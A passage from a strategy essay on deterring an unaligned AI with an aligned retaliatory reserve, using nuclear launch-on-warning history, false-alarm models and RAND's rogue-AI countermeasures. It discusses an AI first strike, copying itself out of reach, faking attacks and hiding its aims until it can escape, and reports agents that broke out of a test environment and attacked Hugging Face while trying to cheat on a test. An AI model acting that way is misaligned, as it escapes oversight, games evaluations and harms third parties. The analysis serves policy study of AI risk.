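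An attacker with a stolen copy of the model could practise on it privately as often as it liked. Nuclear attackers lack this advantage. Winter-Levy explains that a state cannot test malware on a rival's command network without appearing to start a war, and that a simulation is only as accurate as the state's knowledge of the network. He expects nuclear states to protect themselves with several networks that use different software and frequencies. A reserve could similarly run different models on different chips. Its builders would have to check that each model was aligned, and models trained on mostly the same data might still share a weakness.

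### What retaliation could consist of

A surviving reserve still needs a way to hurt its attacker. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three methods the United States might use against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considers only methods that could work globally, at short notice and without help from other countries. He excludes ways to deter or coerce the AI, so applying his findings to retaliation is an inference.

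The most violent method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power lines below. At a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which may destroy small components attached to it. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the field tenfold, which reduces this to 50 volts. Large data centres may have good shielding of this kind. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

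Each explosion produces a field near peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Each pulse would be almost instantaneous, but the atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and he does not know how long that would take. Such an attack could wreck the power grids people depend on, while an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might launch their own weapons.

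A second possibility is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do this:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. This could make most of the internet unreachable quickly, but the government would first need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
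- The operators of the root servers, which underpin the system for turning website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep the system going for a while, and most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
- Workers could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and data could still travel by satellite or private links.

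Any of these would severely disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations, but wouldn't destroy the AI. People would still have to find and destroy the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The last method is to release specialised AI. One version, which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto the rogue AI's computers and use up its processing power. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds copies of the rogue AI and deletes them. It could run on whole data centres, while its target would have to use whatever computing power it could find. Vermeer does not estimate how long either would take. Both would do less damage to infrastructure than the other methods, but people might lose control of them, and restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under control might also make it too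 weak to defeat the rogue AI.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably or effectively against a rogue AI that has already spread. He thinks specialised AI is more promising, though highly speculative. He recommends coordinating with other countries before a crisis and giving prevention the highest priority.

He asks what could stop the AI, but a deterrent only has to make the AI expect to lose more than it gains. Cutting the links between its copies for a month might do that without destroying any of them. But the AI has to believe beforehand that humans would carry out the threat, and it might reasonably doubt that they would black out their own countries.

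Retaliation can be more precise while the AI's location is known. Vermeer notes that authorities could then cut the power to a group of data centres, with far less harm to people. A reserve may therefore lose its best options once the AI moves.

### A target that can spread

A month after a first strike, cities are still in the same place, but software may have moved. At ten gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model file, for example, takes about 13 minutes to copy. Finding enough suitable chips to run the copies would take longer, and building protected data centres would probably take months or years. Within an hour of its strike, an unaligned AI might therefore have made itself very hard to erase, while still depending on the same chips and power stations for some time.

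Even a secure reserve has a deadline if its reach falls as the AI spreads. As an invented example, suppose survival, connection and decision are each 0.95, for a product of 0.857. Reach must then stay above 0.78 for q to exceed the 0.67 needed for deterrence. If reach starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 a day, a threat to retaliate after four days still deters (q = 0.69), but after five days it does not (q = 0.64). A reserve in that position would have to act within days, which is enough time for people to confirm the attack and debate what to do.

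If the AI could spread unnoticed before attacking, it would presumably do so, and then retaliating within a second would be no more effective than waiting a month. Retaliating quickly helps only if the AI spreads quickly after its strike but could not have spread before it, perhaps because copying itself would have exposed it or because it needed computers it captured in the attack.

A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if it destroyed all of the enemy, because the remaining 1% could restore the rest from backups and take over unopposed. The essay's author agreed that agents which care mainly about the future and can easily be rebuilt need a much smaller advantage before they are willing to strike. A single round of retaliation would only delay such an AI, so D, its loss from retaliation, would be small.

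But the commenter's argument assumes that the enemy is completely destroyed. If part of an aligned reserve remained hidden, it could attack each new data centre or power station as the AI built it. These attacks would hinder rebuilding for as long as the reserve lasted, and the AI could not know when its gains would be safe. This threat depends much more on how long the reserve can survive than on how quickly it acts.

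A nuclear state that can't reach its target has a cruder option. Goldstein and Salib point out that a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it is stored, since enough nuclear explosions might trigger a nuclear winter wherever they occurred. That threat could deter an enemy whose people depend on harvests, but an AI doesn't need food, and the famine would harm the people the reserve is meant to protect.

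The strongest remaining reason for a reserve to act quickly is that an AI might be able to put itself out of reach within minutes of attacking. The reserve might then have to retaliate before anyone had confirmed the damage, even if its own forces were safe.

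## Launch on warning, and what would count as warning of an AI attack

A reserve that retaliates before anyone has confirmed the damage depends on its sensors being right. Nuclear planners have argued about this since about 1960, even though sensors can detect incoming missiles and trace them to a launch site. An attack by an unaligned AI might be much harder to detect or trace.

### When to fire

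*Terminology*, a note on launch policy from the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, divides the possible times for firing into three periods: before the enemy has launched anything, while its missiles are in flight, and after the first warhead has detonated. Most civilian writers use "launch on warning" for firing while the missiles are in flight. American officers call this "launch under attack", which the US military's dictionary of terms defined as launching after tactical warning and before the first impact.

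The terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" have caused confusion, some of it perhaps deliberate. Officials have denied having a policy of launch on warning while admitting to one of launch under attack, which sounds as if the warheads have already landed. Some speakers have implied instead that launch on warning relies on one type of sensor, while launch under attack waits for a second type to confirm the warning. The Canadian group had also heard that deterrence theorists sometimes use "launch on warning" to include firing before the enemy has launched anything, on convincing evidence that it is about to.

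"Decide under attack" is a newer idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. When a warning arrives, the president orders a delayed strike, which the president cancels if the warning proves false. If the president dies or loses contact, the surviving forces carry out the order. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) recommends that the United States adopt this policy.

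The most cautious proposal, which the Canadian group advocates, is to launch only after a detonation. Forces that survived the first explosion could fire while other warheads were still on their way, so this differs slightly from riding out the whole attack.

### The case for launching early, and the case against

In the 1970s American planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos and their command posts. Falcone and colleagues say the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979 to deter such a strike. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons thinks both superpowers were probably ready to launch on warning well before 1969, soon after solid fuel made quick launch possible. It adds that planners had another reason not to wait, because they had learned that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion might stop them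 from sending orders.

Launching early saves weapons and also makes an attack harder to plan, because the attacker can't be sure whether its warheads will hit missiles or empty silos. To be confident of success, the attacker would have to defeat the warning system as well as the weapons.

*Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the United States gains nothing from launching on warning. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, 10,000 times each. With one warhead aimed at each silo, 205 ± 9 missiles survived. When Russia used all its deployed ballistic missiles, putting three or four warheads on each silo, 102 ± 9 survived. These figures are pessimistic because the simulations assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disrupted the warheads arriving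 after it. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

The survivors might even be enough for the original war plan. Montoya and Kemp count 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. If planners aim two warheads at each silo and four at each base, these targets need

126 × 2 + 12 × 4 = 300 warheads

Firing all 400 missiles on warning would therefore leave 100 for other targets. If the United States instead waited out an all-out Russian attack, about 102 missiles would survive for those targets. The other 300 warheads would have little left to destroy, because Russia would already have used the weapons they were meant for. The numbers would be less close after a smaller attack, which would leave some Russian silos full, but more American missiles would survive too.

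If a president would retaliate after a real attack anyway, the option to fire early changes the decision only when the alarm is false. Firing early also does not save any Americans, since the incoming warheads will land either way.

This argument depends on enough weapons surviving, and on someone surviving to order their use. Montoya and Kemp accept the first condition, and say the United States could bring the policy back if its silos and submarines became vulnerable. A reserve that would lose most of its machines is already vulnerable. For such a reserve, launching early could also change what happens after a real attack.

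Decide under attack avoids some of the danger of launch on warning by letting leaders cancel the order, but it solves a different problem. Of the four conditions for retaliation, it protects connection and decision, because leaders give the order before the attacker can kill anyone or cut any links. It does little for survival unless the delay gives the forces time to scatter. Falcone and colleagues admit that an enemy might fake a convincing attack, wait for the delayed order and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They think the delay would help, as would backup links that the fake attack had left undamaged. An AI might be better than most enemies at keeping those links down, and it might have a motive to fake an attack if the retaliation would hit somebody else.

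### Attacks slow enough to answer and fast enough to matter

Launching early can help only against a certain range of attacks. Let T be the time an attack takes to disarm the reserve. Let s be the time the reserve needs for detection, assessment, transmission and execution, and let c be the further time people need to check the evidence and make a considered decision. Launch on warning can make a difference only if

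s < T < s + c

If T is shorter than s, the attack destroys the reserve before even an automatic launch could happen. If T is longer than s + c, people can confirm the attack and decide before they lose the means to retaliate, so they have no reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. If the attack can't disarm the reserve at all, T has no limit and waiting is always possible. Montoya and Kemp think the United States is in this last situation.

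For a land-based missile attack, the time needed to launch on warning (s) was about 20 minutes. If a proper investigation (c) took six hours, launch on warning could matter for attacks lasting between 20 minutes and about six hours and 20 minutes. A 30-minute missile flight falls near the bottom of that range. An automated AI reserve might have an s of five seconds and a c of two days. A worm that finished in half a second would be too fast for it, while people would have time to handle a pathogen that took weeks.

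These figures for the reserve are invented, and the lower one assumes that the reserve detects the attack immediately. s might be a week when an attack looks like a series of ordinary faults, even if the reserve's computers respond in milliseconds.

Faster sensors and machines reduce s, which extends the range of attacks where launch on warning is possible to include quicker ones. Well-prepared people reduce c, which shrinks the range at the slower end, because they can deal properly with attacks that would once have forced them to act on a warning. A reserve's builders could spend money on either, but only reducing c makes launching on warning less necessary.

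The twenty hidden sites show how much an early launch might add. After allowing for a common-mode failure, the chance that at least one site survived was about 0.61, and an attacker with G = 100 and D = 150 would hold back only if q exceeded 0.67. Suppose warning comes in time with probability 0.3, and that the launch then works with probability 0.8. An early launch succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. In the other cases the reserve still has its original chance of surviving, so

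q = 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.61 ≈ 0.71

This passes the threshold, even though warning does not arrive in time in seven attacks out of ten. An early launch would need to succeed only about 14% of the time to bring q up to 0.67. As before, the calculation assumes that connection, decision and reach are certain.

It also assumes that whatever disables the sites leaves the warning system alone. Suppose instead that the flaw behind the common-mode failure, which has a 30% chance of disabling every site, also disables the sensors or the launch. An early launch can then help only in the remaining 70% of cases, and

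q = 0.7 × (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.878) ≈ 0.64

The reserve is back below the threshold. If its sensors run on the same kind of software as the machines they protect, launch on warning may fail in the very attacks the reserve needed it for.

### What the sensors would watch

The United States will not treat a missile warning as confirmed until both its satellites and its radars, which work on different principles, detect the attack. A rocket plume is visible from space, nearly impossible to fake and traceable to a particular place.

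Montoya and Kemp point out, however, that neither system can tell whether a missile is carrying an armed warhead, and that Russia has flown unarmed tests from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps some of its silo-based missiles. Cruise missiles and hypersonic vehicles can escape both systems. An attacker may also be able to fake the systems' data, though it can't easily fake a plume. Falcone and colleagues expect terrorists or weaker states to favour inserting false missiles into a warning system over hiding real ones from it, perhaps to start a war between two larger powers.

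A reserve watching for an unaligned AI would have to rely on less distinctive signs. The entries in this table are inferences, except for those in the missile row.

| Sign | What else could cause it | What it reveals about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Missile plume | A test or an accidental launch | The launch site |
| Intrusion into the reserve's computers | Criminals, spies or a badly contained experiment | Often only the last machine the attacker used |
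| Lost contact with several sites | A fire, a software fault or a damaged cable | Nothing |
| Unexplained use of computing power | A bug, theft or heavy legitimate work | Where the machines are, if their owner investigates |
| Physical sabotage | Vandals, or agents of a state | Perhaps who did the damage, but not who hired them |

Intrusions are so common that a reserve could not treat each one as a first strike. Losing contact is more alarming but just as ambiguous. In November 1961, the headquarters of the American bomber force lost its links to NORAD and three radar stations at once, and bomber crews started their engines. According to the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the cause was a small fire at a relay station that all the supposedly independent lines passed through.

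An AI has to run somewhere, so heavy use of computing power could be a sign of an attack, but only if the owner of the machines knows how much use is normal. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a great deal of computing power finding a way out of their test environment before the attack. The test was supposed to measure their maximum ability, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its public products do, so high usage alone would not have looked suspicious.

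Physical damage is easier to verify because people can inspect it, but it may still be hard to trace. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists covertly hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections as one way to slow a rival's AI programme. An AI with money could presumably do the same, and the people it hired might not know who was paying them.

A reserve could copy the nuclear rule and require two different kinds of evidence before acting, such as lost contact with a site and pictures of the damage. The two reports would have to travel by separate routes and through different software, because an attacker who controlled any shared part could fake both. With no past attacks to learn from, the reserve's warning system would have to train on simulations. Falcone and colleagues expect the same for missile warning, and point out that simulations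 are only as accurate as the intelligence they are based on. A system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one, and an unaligned AI's attack could differ far more from the training data.

### Finding out who attacked

Someone still has to work out who is responsible for the attack before retaliating. In RAND's four *Infinite Potential* exercises with a mock National Security Council committee, identifying the attacker mattered more to participants than almost anything else.

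Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercises over two months from spring 2025. Each had different participants, 50 in all, including analysts and current and former officials. The scenario began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell the participants who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled, which were spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

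Before they knew who was responsible, the participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war, and would have moved forces to stop China from acting in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its urgent help, so acting on a wrong guess would have ruled out the response suited to the actual attacker.

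Players leaned towards more aggressive action when they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, so uncertainty did not always make them cautious. These were short role-playing exercises, and the designers decided that attribution would take a week, so the exercises provide little evidence of how long it would really take.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is one real case. OpenAI later found that its agents had used an outside account as a staging area from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attacker that took many thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments and kept moving its control system between public services. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and separate the real damage from decoys,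 which took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a model that it could run on its own machines. A reserve that relied on someone else's models to analyse an attack might have the same trouble when more was at stake.

By then the company knew what the attacker had done but not which model had done it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the agent was sophisticated enough to have come from a leading AI lab, according to ETV Bharat. He was right, but several labs fit that description.

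OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it was investigating them and found Hugging Face credentials among files from the staging account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and said its own investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) says that Hugging Face learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible. Early accounts assumed that one or two agents were involved. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found that about 700 had attacked over six days. METR's review came out more than six weeks after the attack.

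Attribution took about a week, with both companies investigating and the one responsible getting in touch. An unaligned AI might have no owner to come forward. On the other hand, according to OpenAI, these agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a first strike on a reserve might leave clearer clues about who wanted it.

A reserve with orders to retaliate against any AI-run intrusion that spread through several groups of machines would have had enough evidence to act by 16 July, when Hugging Face published its account, but it would not have known what to target. It would also have treated an attempt to steal test answers as the start of a war. Even knowing which system was responsible would not settle who was to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Korea Times, objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue, because people had chosen to switch off its safeguards.

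For an attack like this one, s is closer to a week than to five seconds, because assessment includes finding the attacker. Most fast attacks would then be over before a reserve could launch on warning at the right target. Nuclear planners mostly avoid this problem because very few countries could launch hundreds of missiles and satellites can detect where missiles come from. A reserve could avoid it only if it already knew of a single unaligned AI capable of the attack and where that AI was running.

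### Acting while a rival is still building

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would act even earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) before the project nears completion. On the Canadian group's timeline, this is like firing before the enemy has launched anything. The warning would be evidence about what the rival is building.

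They describe a ladder of responses in which a state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly sabotage it, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres, then bomb them, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Rivals would explain these steps to one another beforehand so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a general war. States would build large data centres far from cities. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

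The clearest threshold they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could respond. A recursion might move too fast for rivals to identify and stop it. A state could also approach the threshold in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The abilities that matter come with general progress, for example in programming, and they can keep improving after training has finished. Even the developers cannot predict them well, and a foreign government has to judge them from a distance.

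MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to win access by threatening sabotage, but without access they don't know when to carry out the threat. Sabotage might also only cause delay. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI would prefer thresholds that are easier to watch, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place.

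Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They don't think a threat needs an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They add that their scheme is a form of pre-emption, but critics judge it by the standards of retaliation. A state can fear losing its project to sabotage without knowing which rival would be responsible. They agree that poor information could push states into attacking too early, but say that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal.

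Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks delay AI by at least six months. That is the product of a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

The reply is persuasive about vague thresholds but weaker about monitoring. An attacker that has to guess where the threshold is may stay well short of it, but the defender also has to guess, and it must decide when to act. If the projections are wrong and a recursion takes weeks, the defender may still be gathering evidence when the recursion ends.

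The proposal has one large advantage over a reserve that waits for an attack. A superintelligence project needs enormous buildings that rivals can find, while an unaligned AI that has already copied itself elsewhere may have no fixed location to target. Acting on early signs therefore looks most practical before an unaligned AI exists or while it is still in one place. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its aims until it could leave.

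### Cutting connections and hitting back

Some responses to a warning are much easier to undo than others. The RAND participants looked for "no-regret" options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible and so could be taken before the attacker was identified. Smith and colleagues list strengthening cyberdefences for important infrastructure and military command, isolating data centres that the attacker might control, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

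OpenAI did much the same on 20 July. In the first hours its staff shut down six computing environments that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used to exchange messages. They also initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from the part of the research system involved. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the responsible family of models had been shut down, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. It then allowed work to restart one case at a time. People made these decisions, but a machine could make many of them in seconds, and a mistake would mostly result in lost work.

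Automatic defence can also remove the need for automatic punishment. If a reserve disconnects its sites when it detects an intrusion, the attacker has to break into each one separately. This increases T, perhaps beyond s + c, and gives people time to investigate. MIRI similarly distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes even a successful attack too damaging to the attacker to be worthwhile. It notes that strategists often consider denial more stable when it is credible.

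Mistakenly disconnecting a hospital or water system to defend against an attack could kill people, and the RAND participants worried about the wider effects of shutdowns they might order. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to keep the reserve offline. Disconnection produces silence, which is one of the signs of attack in the table above. If a separate system treats that silence as grounds for retaliation, a precaution meant to make retaliation unnecessary could trigger it.

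A reserve could also take a useful middle course, though nobody seems to have tested it. It could respond to a warning by disconnecting the data centres where it suspects an unaligned AI is running, without destroying them. People could reconnect the AI within days if an investigation cleared it, or leave it disconnected or erase it if it had attacked. The threat would be serious for a guilty AI but mild for an innocent one, unlike the threat of a missile strike. It would work only while the AI was running somewhere people could isolate.

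### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Being ready to fire early gives the other side a reason to fire earlier still. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Even when neither side wants a war, each has a reason to strike first if it thinks the other might strike out of fear, and knowing this makes both more afraid.

Ellsberg's condition shows how a reserve could defeat itself in this way. With the early launch, q was about 0.71. Using the same values as before (D = 150, G = 100, and a loss of L = 200 if the humans strike first), the critical risk is

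(0.707 × 150 − 100) / 200 ≈ 0.03

The unaligned AI will wait only while it thinks the chance of an imminent human attack is below about 3%. That chance includes launches on a false alarm, because the AI would lose as much from one as from an intended attack. If the AI thinks launch on warning adds more than three percentage points to that chance, the policy undoes the deterrence it was supposed to provide.

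Launch on warning also gives an attacker a reason to hide code in the reserve beforehand or to attack the sensors first, because its best strike is one that is shorter than s or that nobody recognises. Montoya and Kemp describe the nuclear version of this, in which simple ground-based lasers blind the warning satellites. With only radar left, leaders would have less time, and they would also have to decide whether a blinded satellite was a fault, an attack, or an attempt by a third party to confuse them.

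Hendrycks and Khoja count on continuing talks and inspections to keep rival states from misjudging one another, but humans might have no reliable way to inspect an unaligned AI or check what it told them. The AI might be better able to judge the humans. If it could see that a reserve would survive without firing early, q could be as high as under launch on warning, and the AI would have no reason to fear a false alarm from the reserve's sensors.

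## False alarms and the cost of acting on them

How often a reserve would retaliate by mistake depends on its sensors' false alarm rate and on what people or machines do after an alarm. Nobody has run such a reserve, but the United States and the Soviet Union ran missile warning systems for decades, and false alarms were routine. In a report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 occasions in 1979 when American officers conferred about a detection that might have threatened North America. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that computers and communications equipment might also produce false data two or three times a year. Duty officers dismissed nearly all of these alarms within minutes. Four of the more serious false alarms, two American and two Russian, are well documented.

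### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a huge Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) says that test software had somehow passed into the live display and that NORAD could never reproduce the fault, though the usual account is that a technician had loaded a training tape into a live NORAD computer. A military aide rang Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles on their way, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) credits the raw satellite data, which showed no launches, with revealing that the alarm was false. The agreement between the screens was weak evidence of an attack because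 the network had spread the simulated data widely, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains.

A 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. The bomber command's display showed two missiles, then 200, and crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the warning was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. It did recur three days later, and the program missed it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert*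 (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite misidentified reflected sunlight as an American missile launch, then reported four more launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) says he was largely guessing. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

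On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It set off an alarm in Russia because it looked on radar like a Trident missile from a submarine. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues think that satellites reassured the Russians by showing no launches from the American missile fields. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators.

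Experts still disagree about how serious the 1995 alarm was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports that a former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while Pavel Podvig rates it 3 out of 10. Podvig had co-written the 2000 article, which says that President Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. By 2020 he thought the alarm had probably never reached Yeltsin, and that officials might have staged the famous scene with the nuclear briefcase the next day.

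In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people could check the warning almost at once against a second kind of sensor, or at least through a separate route to the sensors. They still had to consult it and be willing to wait for the answer. In 1983, Petrov had no second sensor for several minutes, so his doubt was the only check during that time.

An automated system that required both satellites and radars to detect an attack would not have launched in any of the four false alarms, provided it read the sensors directly. If it had relied on NORAD's processed warnings instead, it would probably have launched in 1979. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* points out that requiring two kinds of sensor cannot screen out errors that arise elsewhere in the system, such as those caused by the faulty chip, or real events that both kinds would register as a launch. Petrov's reasoning would be easy to program as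 a minimum number of missiles, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and an attacker who learned the number could launch fewer.

These alarms also happened at fairly lucky moments. The National Security Archive cites the view of Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents in nuclear forces, that officers might have been much more nervous if one of the American alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

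### A model of mistaken launches

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated how often false alarms might lead the United States or Russia to launch. It used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how something could fail, with the failure at the top and its possible causes underneath. "AND" joins causes that must all be present, and "OR" joins causes when any one of them is enough.

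The tree follows the three American conferences. Officers hold a Missile Display Conference when one sensor picks something up, and a Threat Assessment Conference when a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it. The third, a Missile Attack Conference, brings in the president. In calm times, a mistaken launch happens only if a false alarm reaches the second conference, is promoted to the third, and leaders then decide to launch.

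Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as Poisson arrivals. This means that alarms come at random but at a steady average rate, and that one alarm makes the next neither more nor less likely. If x is the average number a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−x × t)

An OR adds the rates of different kinds of alarm together. An AND multiplies a rate by the chance that the next condition holds. For example, their inputs imply an average of about 1.7 second-level alarms a year in the two countries together, and a one-in-three chance that leaders would launch if an alarm reached them in calm times. If officers promoted 2% of these alarms (a figure chosen here for illustration), mistaken launches would come at a rate of

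1.7 × 0.02 × 0.33 ≈ 0.011 a year

or about one every 90 years.

The model assumes that the rules change in a crisis, when both countries would launch on evidence from one kind of sensor and treat any alarm not explained in time as serious. NORAD had planned to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

How quickly officers can explain an alarm therefore matters most in a crisis. If that takes y minutes on average and they have w minutes, the chance that they run out of time is e^(−w/y). The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the paper puts y at about 3.5 minutes and, for American leaders launching on warning, puts w at about 20 minutes against land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes against missiles from submarines. The chance of running out of time is then about 0.3% for land-based missiles and 40% for submarine missiles.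 At 149 first-level alarms a year, the middle value in the American data, a three-week crisis would bring between eight and nine. Officers would probably explain all of them in time if they seemed to indicate land-based missiles, but would run out of time on three or four if they seemed to indicate missiles from submarines.

The other main inputs are these:

- First-level alarms: between 43 and 255 a year, from American records for 1977 to 1983.
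- Second-level alarms: none in four of those seven years and two in each of the other three.
- Crises: most likely one every 50 years, but anywhere from none to three. Each lasts 13 to 30 days, which is roughly how long the Cuban missile crisis lasted, depending on how one counts.
- The chance of a launch after an alarm reaches leaders in a crisis: anything from 0 to 1, because there are no cases to go on.

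Barrett and colleagues used a computer to draw values from these ranges 10,000 times. They ran one version in which leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and another in which leaders would believe it only in a crisis.

| When leaders might launch by mistake | Mean annual probability | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Only in crises | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

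Under the inputs, the two countries are in crisis for an average of about 14 hours a year, but those hours account for about half the risk in the first version. Marsh similarly found in 1985 that accidental war was unlikely if leaders waited for warnings from two kinds of sensor, but significantly more likely if they acted on one. If both countries kept their submarines far enough from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the median in the first version would fall from 0.009 to 0.003.

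The ranges span a factor of several hundred or more, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges and the general pattern more than any single figure. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the data were already about 30 years old in 2013. The model treats Russia's warning system as a copy of America's and leaves out many ways the system could fail, though some of the model's inputs are probably too high. Decades without a nuclear war are also a weak test of the model, since 37 such years rule out only an annual probability above 8% (with 95% confidence).

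The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. For calm periods, it comes from a single case, the Norwegian rocket, in which they did not launch. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases, and the same statistical method would raise the average chance of a launch from a third to a half simply because there is so little data. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to estimate a probability because experts disagree about how close each one came.

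The structure of the model probably applies to an aligned reserve, though none of these numbers does. Any reserve would have some rate of false alarms, a chance that each one gets through the checks, and tense periods when the checks are weaker.

### How much evidence an alarm needs

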